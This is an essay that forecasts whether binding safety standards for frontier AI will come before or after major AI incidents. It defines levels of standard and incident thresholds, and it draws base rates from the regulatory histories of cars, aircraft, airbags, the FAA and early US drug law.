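# Will binding AI safety standards arrive before or after major incidents? A forecast from the history of regulation

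## What is being forecast, and what would count as an answer

A binding safety standard is a legal duty about safety that a government can enforce with penalties or by stopping the product. Cars, aircraft, medicines and industrial chemicals all have such standards, and for most of them the law came only after people had died. AI is at an earlier stage. Companies sell it to the public, some people have come to harm, and a few governments have passed safety laws, several of them mild. The forecast is about whether a binding safety standard for the most capable AI systems will come before or after such a system causes a major incident.

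The answer depends on what counts as a binding standard and what counts as a major incident. Binding standards range from a law that makes a company publish its safety plan to one that forbids any sale without a licence. Incidents range from a single death to a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars. The law will probably come first if the mildest law is paired with the worst disaster, and second if the licence is paired with the single death. A forecaster therefore has to define both terms before looking at any history.

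### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function, which includes the newest model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT but not an email spam filter. Last year's frontier models are ordinary today, so lawmakers need a more stable definition. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's copy).

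A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. If a commuter's train ran late on 20 of the last 100 mornings, the base rate for lateness is 20%. The *reference class* is the set of cases the forecaster picks as comparable. Counting only snowy mornings, for example, would give the commuter a different number. There is rarely one right choice. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes for the danger that advanced AI might pose to human survival. One was other threats that people have plausibly alleged could end humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological warfare. The estimates in that class ran from zero to 0.056%, and two ways of averaging them gave 0.00539% and 0.000365%, about fifteen times apart, so a forecaster who has settled on a class still has choices to make.

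A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a fifteen-year-old boiler that still works, it is the chance that the boiler breaks down this year. A *censored case* is a technology that still has no standard, so we know only that its wait is longer than the time elapsed so far. Dropping censored cases makes governments appear to regulate faster than they do.

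*Regulatory lag* is the time from a technology's first commercial use, or from its first serious harm, to the first binding safety standard. If a dangerous crossing opens in 2010 and the town installs a traffic light in 2016, the lag is six years. Writers use different starting points, so the starting point always needs to be stated. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013, measures lag from when the technology becomes feasible. The notes also distinguish lag from "regulatory delay", the time that a feasible technology waits for permission. Software usually needs no permission, so it is subject to lag rather than delay.

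### Four dates

For any technology, four dates are worth finding:

1. the first commercial use;
2. the first recorded death;
3. the *trigger event*, meaning the accident or scandal that came just before a law and that people credit with its passage;
4. the first binding national safety standard.

The wait from first use to the standard is how long the public had the product without legal protection. The wait from first death to the standard is how long governments left a known danger alone. The wait from trigger event to standard is usually far shorter. It makes governments look more responsive than they are, because historians can name a trigger only for laws that passed, which leaves out scandals that led nowhere. Political scientists use the term *policy window* for a short period in which a law can pass because public attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

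The lag between a technology and its regulation can vary widely depending on the start date and on what counts as a rule. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, is an example. It is a financial case with no deaths, but the 2013 notes supply the dates. The practice became possible in about 1998. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the main US share index was down more than 9% at its worst. On June 10, 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that made exchanges pause trading in a share whose price had moved at least 10% in five minutes. The rules came twelve years after the practice became possible and five weeks after the crash. The notes nevertheless list high-frequency trading as still waiting, with a lag of "more than five years", because nobody had passed US legislation aimed at the practice itself.

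The fourth date requires a national standard. California and New York have passed binding AI laws, but comparing these state laws with national car or drug laws gives AI a somewhat easier test than the older technologies had.

### Three levels of standard

A level 1 standard is a duty to disclose, or to follow one's own safety plan. SB 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company decides what the framework contains, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, but the law penalizes the company for departing from it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments before SB 53. Those commitments could be detailed, and Bengio and colleagues count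 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But a company could drop a voluntary plan without breaking any law, so voluntary plans don't count as standards here.

At level 2, the government sets the requirements. New York briefly had such a law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year. In March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that dropped both the prohibition and the audit. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions. The amended law is close to California's, so New York went from level 2 to level 1 in about three months, even though it had a binding AI safety law on its books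 throughout.

Level 3 means approval before release, or a standing power to block. A driving test works this way, since nobody may drive alone until an examiner agrees. Under the amended RAISE Act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence but is not level 3, since Cooley describes no decision by the regulator about whether the model is safe.

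A *release restriction* is a government order that stops or delays the first public release of an AI model on safety grounds. It is a single act, unlike a level 3 standard, which is a lasting rule, and a regulator can hold the power to block a release for years without using it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a write-up of a survey that closed in June 2026, reports experts' estimates of when the US, the UK or the EU would first issue such an order. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a release restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

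### Three thresholds for an incident

A *major incident* is a single event that causes deaths or financial loss above a stated threshold. Harm that builds up across separate events, such as a thousand unrelated frauds, does not count. The lowest of the three thresholds used here is any death, which matches the second of the four dates.

The next threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's original RAISE Act used these figures, and so did a draft of California's SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Both states later lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion. Their laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, so the threshold here, which counts only deaths, is harder to reach.

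The remaining threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel of experts has estimated when AI will first cause harm on that scale. It requires a hundred times as much financial damage as the threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, but only half as many deaths. An accident that killed 70 people would meet the institute's threshold and miss the other one, while a $5 billion outage that killed nobody would meet the other one but neither the institute's threshold nor "any death". The world may therefore not cross the three thresholds in order.

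Other writers set a much higher threshold. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Two experts who both say a catastrophe is likely may be thinking of events whose death tolls differ by a factor of 10,000.

The cause of an event can be as open to dispute as its size. SB 53 covers harm to which a model would "materially contribute", but it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The institute's forecasters named military systems among the more likely sources of a major AI incident, so the same deaths could count under one definition but not the other.

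### Nine questions

Three levels of standard and three thresholds for incident size make nine questions. Each empty cell below represents the question of whether a standard of at least that level will exist before an incident reaches that threshold.

| | Any death | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 50 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1:** disclose, or follow one's own plan | | | |
| **Level 2:** meet requirements set by government | | | |
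| **Level 3:** approval before release, or a standing power to block | | | |

The answers differ between cells for a simple reason, which hazard rates make visible. Suppose that in each year a standard arrives at rate *s* and an incident at rate *h*, that both rates stay constant, and that neither depends on the other. Then the probability that the standard comes first is

*s* / (*s* + *h*).

With invented numbers, if a disclosure law arrives at a rate of 20% a year and a very large incident at 5%, the law comes first with probability 20/25, or 80%. If a licensing law arrives at 4% a year and a smaller incident at 20%, the law comes first with probability 4/24, or about 17%. Both results could hold for the same country in the same decade. Moving down the table cannot raise the probability, since any law that satisfies a lower row also satisfies the rows above it. Moving across could raise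 or lower it, because the incident thresholds are not nested in the same way.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, since accidents plainly do cause laws, but this affects the formula less than it seems to. If a disaster kills 100 people and a law follows a year later, the disaster still came first, and the speed of the response changes only the length of the lag. An incident below the threshold, however, can change the order. An accident that kills ten people might push a legislature to pass a licensing law years before any accident kills a hundred. The incident would then come first in the left-hand column, and the standard it caused would come first in the middle one. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents reasoned similarly about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, expecting warning events to bring protective rules before it.

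### Why expect a lag at all

The classic theoretical argument for lag comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets it out, avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that it does or will do harm, and being able to change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", but by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

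Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but by then the car was hard to change. Collingridge put this down to interdependence, since changing a mature technology means changing the many others tied to it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses a political reason, which is that groups form around a product and have an interest in keeping it in use.

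If this is right, the usual order is incident first and standard second, because societies learn what to regulate from harm. But the argument gives no timescale, and its strictest version is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and concludes that the tension is real and widespread but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording suggests. Control has worked well where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as a new kind of factory may when it emits a pollutant whose effects chemists already know. It has also worked where a few competent organisations run the dangerous equipment and everyone dreads an accident, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. It has worked badly where scientists first had to discover how the harm happened, as with the chemicals that destroyed ozone, and where the technology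 was diffuse and hard to define. The review lists artificial intelligence among the hard-to-define technologies.

That classification predates the present generation of models, and it fits frontier AI less well than AI in general. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be crude, but it is a definite boundary, and Brookings estimates that only about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. Frontier AI therefore somewhat resembles nuclear power in how it can be controlled, though in how little is known about its effects it is much more like Collingridge's early car. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's view but a little more pessimistic about acting early, since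 he thought that regulators at that stage lacked knowledge but could still correct mistakes easily.

Croy's main objection is that prediction is a matter of degree, and that few technologies are either wholly opaque or understood too late. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of a petrol one. For frontier AI, California's legislators set a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries and named biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as possible causes, without waiting for an incident of that size. It is unknown whether they foresaw the right harms. But they regulated on the basis of a prediction, which Collingridge thought nearly impossible. This is the best theoretical reason to think that binding standards could come before major incidents for AI, at least in the case of milder laws.

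### Existing and adequate

A standard can exist but protect few people. The June 2010 trading pauses applied only to shares in two large indexes and to selected derivatives, so trading could halt in a share while continuing in a product that tracked its price. New York's amended law is a binding standard by any reasonable definition, but it no longer forbids releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

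This forecast is about whether and when binding standards exist, not whether they are adequate. People who disagree about everything else can agree on the date a law passed. Adequacy is hard to judge even in hindsight, because a long quiet period after a law may mean that the law works, that the danger was always small, or that luck has held. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point even about nuclear power, which it treats as a success. Because the forecast doesn't measure adequacy, some of its answers will be less comforting than they sound. If a legislature passes a disclosure law in one year and an AI system kills a hundred people in the next, the standard still counts as having come first.

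## Cars and aircraft: seventy years against about twelve

Americans had been buying cars for seventy years before federal law regulated their safety design. Passenger flights came under federal safety law after only about twelve years, and that law was stricter. Both technologies developed in the same country within about two decades of each other, so comparing them gives some idea of what delays safety laws.

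| | Cars (United States) | Aircraft (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1896 | 1914 |
| First recorded death | 1899 | 1908 |
| Trigger event | General Motors scandal, March 1966 | None; the industry asked for a law |
| First binding national standard | Act of September 1966; first rules in force in 1967 and 1968 | Act of May 1926; first rules on December 31, 1926 |
| Lag from first commercial use | 70 years | 12 years |
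| Lag from first death | 67 years | 18 years |

### Cars, 1896 to 1966

The American car industry is usually dated from 1896, when the Duryea brothers of Springfield, Massachusetts, built and sold thirteen cars. On September 13, 1899, an electric taxi struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. He died the next day, the first person on record in the United States to die after being hit by a motor vehicle. The police arrested the taxi driver, and for the next sixty years American law mostly treated road deaths as the driver's fault.

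The states legislated early. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903. These laws were binding, but they governed how people drove, not what manufacturers sold. Many were also weak. In 1946 President Harry Truman complained that anyone in Missouri, his home state, could buy a driving licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore. *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, Weingroff's 2003 history for the Federal Highway Administration, recounts that Truman had earlier found, as a senator, that only seven or eight jurisdictions required drivers to know anything about driving, such as how to tell a green light from a red one. His bill to set minimum requirements for drivers failed in the House of Representatives, where members held that roads were a matter for the states.

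US road deaths reached 39,969 in 1941, fell below 24,000 in 1943 because of petrol rationing, then climbed past 41,000 in 1962 and 49,000 in 1965. In *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (LBJ Library, 1966), President Lyndon Johnson put the total for the century at more than 1.5 million, nearly three times the country's losses in all its wars.

For most of this period the federal government held conferences on road safety. Herbert Hoover called two as commerce secretary in the 1920s, Truman held several, and Dwight Eisenhower added a presidential committee and a national Safe Driving Day. The first law on the design of whole cars came in August 1964, and it covered only cars the government bought. The House had passed the bill, sponsored by Kenneth Roberts of Alabama, in 1959 and 1962, but it died in the Senate both times. It passed in 1964 after Roberts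 agreed to support a senator's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. The law led to 17 requirements, including padded dashboards and seat belt anchorages. These were conditions of purchase rather than binding standards, since a manufacturer could ignore them by not selling to the government.

A 1965 law, the Baldwin Amendment, was weaker still. It directed every state to have a highway safety programme, but House and Senate negotiators removed the penalty for not having one, which was a loss of federal road money. Senator Abraham Ribicoff called what remained "a pious statement". Narrow federal laws on brake fluid (1962) and on seat belts sold as separate parts (1963) were binding, and counting these component laws as car regulation would shorten the seventy-year lag by about four years.

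On November 30, 1965, Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers were selling cars with dangerous designs. Its first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors model whose rear end tended to slide out, which could make the car roll over. General Motors had hired private detectives to look for damaging information about Nader. The press reported this in early March 1966, and on March 22 the company's president, James Roche, apologised before Ribicoff's Senate subcommittee and a national television audience. The House passed a car safety bill by 371 votes to 0 in August, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9, just over nine months after the book came out.

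The law followed the scandal by less than six months, but the scandal did not produce the bill. Ribicoff's hearings had begun a year earlier, and Johnson had sent Congress his own proposal on March 2, three weeks before Roche's apology. The publicity probably did more to strengthen the law than to hasten it. Weingroff recounts that the car makers first wanted no bill at all, then asked for one that would let them and the states set the standards, and finally accepted mandatory federal standards. A reporter for the trade paper *Automotive News* called the final text "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago", and the University of Delaware Library describes it as much more stringent than the administration's first bill. Without the detectives, Congress might well have passed a milder law at about the same time.

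The Act required the government to write performance standards for new cars and set a fine of up to $1,000 per violation, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Haddon, 1967), a letter from the first head of the new safety agency to a seat belt trade group, shows that belts made after February 28, 1967 had to meet the federal standard, and that cars had to have belts from January 1, 1968. This is a level 2 standard, and car manufacturers still don't need approval before they sell a new model.

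### Aircraft, 1903 to 1926

Orville Wright made the first sustained powered flight on December 17, 1903. Thomas Selfridge, a US Army lieutenant, was the first person to die in an aeroplane crash. He was Wright's passenger during an Army trial on September 17, 1908. Scheduled passenger service began on January 1, 1914, with a flying boat that carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida.

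Flying remained dangerous after the First World War. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's history of the period, pilots flew 200 to 500 feet above the ground to follow roads and railways, landed at night by the light of bonfires, and "fatal accidents were routine". The Air Commerce Act of May 20, 1926, therefore followed many fatal accidents, but no single crash led to it. Its advocates ran aviation businesses or wanted to, and they believed that aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential until the federal government made them safer.

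The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* profiles the Chicago lawyer and wartime flying instructor who was the Act's main architect and first administrator. MacCracken issued the first regulations on December 31, 1926. They required licences for all aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, their pilots and the mechanics who repaired them. Anyone who failed to apply by the spring of 1927 faced a $500 fine. The Buhl Airster was the first aircraft model to receive a federal certificate.

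Under this forecast's definitions, the 1926 Act was a level 3 standard because an aircraft needed the government's approval before it could fly commercially. Aviation went straight to level 3 in about twelve years, while cars took seventy years to reach level 2 and stopped there. A country can evidently skip the milder levels, and a forecast that assumes they come in order would leave out that possibility.

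The twelve-year figure for aircraft depends on the start date. The Florida line closed after about four months, and paid exhibition flying had begun around 1910, which would make the lag sixteen years. Counting from the Wrights' first flight gives 23 years, and counting from the Air Mail Act of 1925, which the FAA credits with making a profitable airline industry possible, gives one. For cars, the latest reasonable start is probably 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, and that still gives a lag of 58 years. The lag for cars is longer under any reasonable choice of dates, but the ratio ranges from about three to one to more than fifty to one.

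### Scattered deaths and conspicuous ones

Perhaps the most natural explanation is that plane crashes get more news coverage than car crashes. In 1947, Truman called the challenge of road deaths "no less urgent because it is less spectacular." If the 33,500 people killed on the roads the year before had died at the same time in one town, he said, the whole world would have been shocked.

Later aviation law fits this explanation closely. In 1931 a crash killed Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach, and the public called for more federal oversight. Another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, and Congress rebuilt the system with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The Federal Aviation Act followed on August 23, 1958, and created an independent agency responsible for civil aviation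 safety. By Weingroff's figures, road crashes killed about 104 Americans a day in 1956, or about 128 every thirty hours.

But this doesn't explain the first law in either case. The Air Commerce Act came thirty years before the Grand Canyon collision, and its historians don't single out any crash that led to it. The car law followed a scandal about detectives, after annual road deaths had been above 30,000 for two decades. At least in these two industries, conspicuous accidents seem more likely to tighten existing regulation than to start it.

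The contrast also shows a problem with the incident thresholds used in this forecast, which count single events. No American airliner accident killed a hundred people until 1956, so by a threshold of a hundred deaths, aviation got its binding standard thirty years before its first major incident. By the same threshold, cars have still not had a major incident, because no single American crash has killed that many people, even though crashes have killed well over a million in total.

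### Blaming the driver

The car's defenders blamed road deaths on drivers, which made vehicle design seem irrelevant. Safety campaigners spoke of "the nut behind the wheel" and of the three E's: enforcement, education and engineering. Nader observed that enforcement and education were aimed at the motorist and engineering, in practice, at the road. In 1961 the president of General Motors, John Gordon, dismissed the idea of federal rules on vehicle design as the work of "self-styled experts".

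The way officials collected data reinforced this view. Police recorded accidents as traffic violations, because their job was to decide who had broken the law. Anyone who added up the reports would find that drivers had caused nearly all accidents and conclude that the remedy was better drivers, or at least fewer bad ones. But a 1965 analysis by the federal Bureau of Public Roads found that almost entirely different people had accidents each year. Removing every driver who had two or more accidents in one year would have had almost no effect on the number of accidents in the next.

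The choice of statistic also mattered. The National Safety Council, a private body that compiled the national figures, measured progress in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which fell from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1962. Nader preferred deaths per 100,000 people, which were 26.1 in 1940 and 24.9 in 1964. Each mile had become much safer to drive, but Americans drove so many more miles that a person's chance of dying on the road in a given year had hardly changed.

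The Council defended itself forcefully, pointing out that Hoover's conference had made 26 recommendations on vehicle design and three on regulating it, and that the car industry supplied only about 6% of the Council's income. It also complained that Nader had ignored whether people would wear seat belts. The Council turned out to be right about that, as the history of the airbag shows.

Lawmakers could blame operators for accidents and still regulate the machine. Pilots made many fatal mistakes in the 1920s, and the 1926 regulations covered the pilot, the mechanic and the aircraft together. Cars were unusual because lawmakers regulated the driver for sixty years but not the vehicle.

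### Industries that fight rules and industries that ask for them

Industry opposition, the explanation Nader argued for most strongly, accounts well for the last part of the car's seventy years. Nader blamed car makers for the Senate's failure to pass the Roberts bill after 1959. Once the bill became law, he said, officials let company engineers comment on the draft standards up to printing, and the final version endorsed safety devices that the companies already sold as options.

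Lobbying explains less of the delay before the 1950s. Truman's Senate bill concerned driving licences, and the national safety programme from his 1946 conference dealt mainly with roads, enforcement, education and drivers. Car makers had little to oppose until the 1950s because few people in Washington were proposing to regulate cars. On this reading, the belief that drivers were to blame explains roughly the first fifty-five years, and lobbying explains most of the rest. The two causes overlap, though, because the industry was partly responsible for that belief. Four car executives founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937, and the industry paid for it to promote better driving and better roads.

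Aviation companies asked for safety regulation and car companies fought it because they faced opposite commercial problems. Car makers sold millions of vehicles to people who were used to the danger and thought they were good drivers. Airlines had to persuade people to trust a stranger to fly them in a machine known for fatal crashes, and one airline's crash could scare away another's customers. Careful firms therefore stood to gain financially from a safety rule that bound everyone. The car industry's standard line was that "safety doesn't sell", although Nader disputed the sales figures behind it.

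Aviation also got government help in return for being regulated. The Air Commerce Act required the Department of Commerce to promote flying as well as regulate it, and the department soon put up light beacons so that mail pilots could fly at night. By early 1929 a lighted airway crossed the continent. Car makers were offered no similar bargain in 1966, since governments had already been building roads for decades without setting requirements for vehicle design.

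A law that an industry requests may come quickly, but it can leave the regulator uncomfortably close to the companies. MacCracken had been a governor of the National Aeronautic Association until 1926. In 1930, after he had returned to private practice, the postmaster general asked him to chair the meetings that divided up airmail routes. Most of the contracts went to three large airlines, and the Senate later held him in contempt when he refused to testify about it. The same worry remained in the 1990s, when a federal prosecutor told a senior FAA official, "You are supposed to regulate, not represent, the airlines".

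Federalism is another possible cause, independent of what either industry wanted. Aeroplanes cross state lines within an hour or two, so they were an obvious subject for national law, whereas traffic had been a state matter since 1901. Even in 1965 the head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was telling audiences that the states had sovereignty over the roads. That argument was strong for speed limits but weak for vehicle design, because manufacturers sell the same car everywhere. By 1966 several governors accepted this, including Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, who told reporters that he could not see how states could set standards for new cars.

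Two cases are too few to determine how much each of the four explanations contributed. But industry demand is the only one that fits aviation's unusual history, in which a strict law arrived early and without a disaster.

### The airbag: thirty-two years after the Act

The 1966 Act gave a federal agency the power to write standards, but each standard then had its own lag, and the airbag's was unusually long. John Hetrick patented an inflating safety cushion for cars in 1953. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay on the history of safety rules, gives 1998 as the year airbags became compulsory in all new American passenger cars. That is 45 years after the patent and 32 after the Act.

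Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, writing for the Supreme Court, counted about 60 official notices in the first fourteen years or so of the dispute. The main turns were these:

- **1967.** The government required seat belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them.
- **1969.** It proposed "passive restraints", devices that protect people who do nothing to protect themselves. These were airbags and belts that fastened automatically.
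- **1972.** It ordered passive restraints for front seats in all cars built after August 1975. In the meantime manufacturers could fit an "ignition interlock", which stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, and most of them planned to.
- **1974.** Drivers hated the interlock. Congress banned any standard that required it and gave itself a veto over future passive restraint rules.
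- **1976.** Transportation Secretary William Coleman found that the devices worked and were affordable, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist.
- **1977.** His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it, with all new cars to comply by the 1984 model year.
- **1981.** The Reagan administration reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic troubles, and then cancelled the rule.
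- **1983.** The Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified the cancellation.

A new rule followed, with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to the Justice Department's defense of it in court. The rule still let manufacturers choose automatic belts instead of airbags, and Congress did not pass a law specifically requiring airbags until 1991.

The delay had several causes. Manufacturers fought the rule, drivers' opposition ended the interlock, Coleman gave way because he expected a public backlash, and two new administrations each reversed the policy, in opposite directions. The history also supports the National Safety Council's complaint, since a seat belt rule that assumed people would buckle up achieved far less than its designers hoped.

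It is hard to estimate how many people died because of the delay. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but it assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts could be detached and left off for good. A rule that took effect on time might therefore have saved far fewer than 12,000 people a year. In their 2017 history, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst say only that deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives".

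Their wider finding, which matters more for interpreting dates in a table, is that NHTSA had largely given up writing new standards by the mid-1980s, after a run of defeats in court, and turned to recalling defective cars. When it returned to standards, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. American cars have had a binding federal standard continuously since the 1960s, but for long stretches NHTSA made manufacturers change very little.

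### Tombstone agencies

Aviation regulators reached a strict standard early, yet they are accused of acting only after many people die, a harsher criticism than slowness. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida. The next month Mary Schiavo, inspector general of the Department of Transportation, told the press that people called the FAA "the tombstone agency". *Tombstone Agency*, Popik's entry on the phrase's history, gives her reason: "they wait for a major loss of life before making a safety change."

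Lutte and Bowen, in *The FAA*, tested this in 2000. They took the six accidents between 1988 and 1999 in which a scheduled US airline flight killed at least a hundred people, and measured what the FAA did in the year before and the year after each one. They counted inspections, fines, warnings, suspensions and new rules. Then they asked airline safety staff, pilots, inspectors and researchers how far each kind of action improves safety, and used the answers as weights. If *A* is the number of actions of one kind and *w* is its weight, the score for a year is

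(*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

| Accident | Place | Change in the FAA's score |
|---|---|---|
| ValuJet 592 | United States | +267.6% |
| TWA 800 | United States | +45.2% |
| United 232 | United States | +29.6% |
| USAir 427 | United States | +4.9% |
| American 965 | Colombia | −9.9% |
| Pan Am 103 | Scotland | −11.5% |

Lutte and Bowen conclude that the FAA deserves its nickname. The increases alone are weak evidence for that, because a diligent agency would also inspect more after a crash. ValuJet 592 and TWA 800 crashed within ten weeks of each other, so the same burst of public attention could have caused the increases after both. Inspections also make up most of the score, so it is little help in judging whether the FAA writes its rules too late.

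The two decreases are more informative. Regulators can learn as much about an American airline from a crash in Colombia as from one in Florida, so an agency responding to information would have reacted to both. The table shows roughly what we would expect from an agency responding to television coverage and Congress. The sample is still tiny, and Pan Am 103 was a bombing, which more maintenance inspections would not have prevented.

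The main reply to the tombstone charge is that an agency which writes rules before it has accident data has to guess, and wrong guesses can kill people. Airbags are again the best example. The Mercatus Center (1998), a George Mason University research centre generally sceptical of regulation, reported that NHTSA attributed 105 deaths to the force of airbags and the position of the people they struck. Thirteen of the dead were infants in rear-facing seats, whose heads were close to the bag. Federal tests had included requirements designed to protect an average-sized man. NHTSA found that the first generation of airbags had saved thousands of people but harmed those who sat too close, especially children. Manufacturers redesigned the bags in 1998 and 1999, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) then required future bags to pose less risk to small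 women and young children.

This supports the reply only in part. Regulators had argued about airbags for nearly three decades, but the full danger to children became clear only when millions of airbags were on the road. If a rule's faults appear only in use, waiting longer to write it does not help much, and it may be better to write it early and revise it often. Fodouop (2023) proposes this for self-driving cars in *The Road to Optimal Safety*. Fodouop argues that overly strict standards would delay a technology that could prevent many deaths, while lax ones would let avoidable crashes continue, so NHTSA should update its rules after each crash using the data these cars record. In practice, NHTSA ordered companies in June 2021 to report crashes. By Fodouop's count, crashes involving automated driving had killed ten people in the previous five years.

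The reply also doesn't justify inaction by an agency that already has the data. On June 12, 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and cut most of the pilot's controls, but he landed safely. Investigators traced the failure to a badly designed latch. According to the Washington Monthly, the National Transportation Safety Board immediately urged the FAA to require a correction on every DC-10. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974, the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. A binding order came only after those deaths, although the Windsor accident had given the FAA a complete warning without killing anyone.

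Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had held the power to approve or refuse aircraft for decades, and it had approved the 737 MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work. After the first crash, it ordered new instructions for pilots but let the fleet keep flying. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

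Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and tightens the agency's control over company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. Both crashes had happened abroad, to foreign airlines, so Congress did not follow the pattern that Lutte and Bowen found in the FAA. Congress acted about 26 months after the first crash, almost exactly as long as it took to pass the Act of 1958 after the Grand Canyon collision.

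## Medicines and industrial chemicals: fast laws after disasters, slow laws for slow harms

Congress acted faster on medicines than on air crashes. It passed a drug law eight months after contaminated antitoxin killed children in St. Louis in 1901. A second law came eight months after a poisonous syrup killed about a hundred people in 1937, and a third came eleven months after a German doctor traced a wave of birth defects to thalidomide in 1961. The record on industrial chemicals is more mixed. Sudden releases of toxic gas led to new laws within two to six years, but some chemicals that cause harm slowly were still sold decades after the first signs of harm.

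### Vaccines and labels, 1902 and 1906

Producers made diphtheria antitoxin by injecting horses with diphtheria toxin and collecting serum from their blood. The German company Hoechst began selling it soon after a Berlin hospital tested it at the end of 1891, and American laboratories quickly followed. In the autumn of 1901, a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after a doctor gave her the antitoxin. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod, 2002) recounts how city health officials traced the serum to a horse named Jim, who had produced more than 30 quarts of antitoxin before he caught tetanus. Two officials had let some of his contaminated serum go out, and twelve more children died. Soon afterwards, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

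President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on July 1, 1902. It required a federal licence for any establishment that made vaccines, serums or antitoxins for interstate sale. This made it a level 3 standard, and it came about ten years after the first commercial sale. Doctors and journalists had worried about these products before 1901, but according to Junod nobody had drafted a law. The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed one after the deaths, and the District's commissioners took it through Congress with almost no publicity. Congress didn't consult the Public Health Service, which had been considering its own bill.

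The Food and Drugs Act of June 30, 1906, covered medicines in general and was much milder. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) says the Act banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade. A drug sold under a name in the official pharmacopoeia had to match the published standard for strength, quality and purity, unless the manufacturer printed a different standard on the bottle, in which case the drug had to meet that one. Labels also had to state the quantity of alcohol, narcotics and certain other substances.

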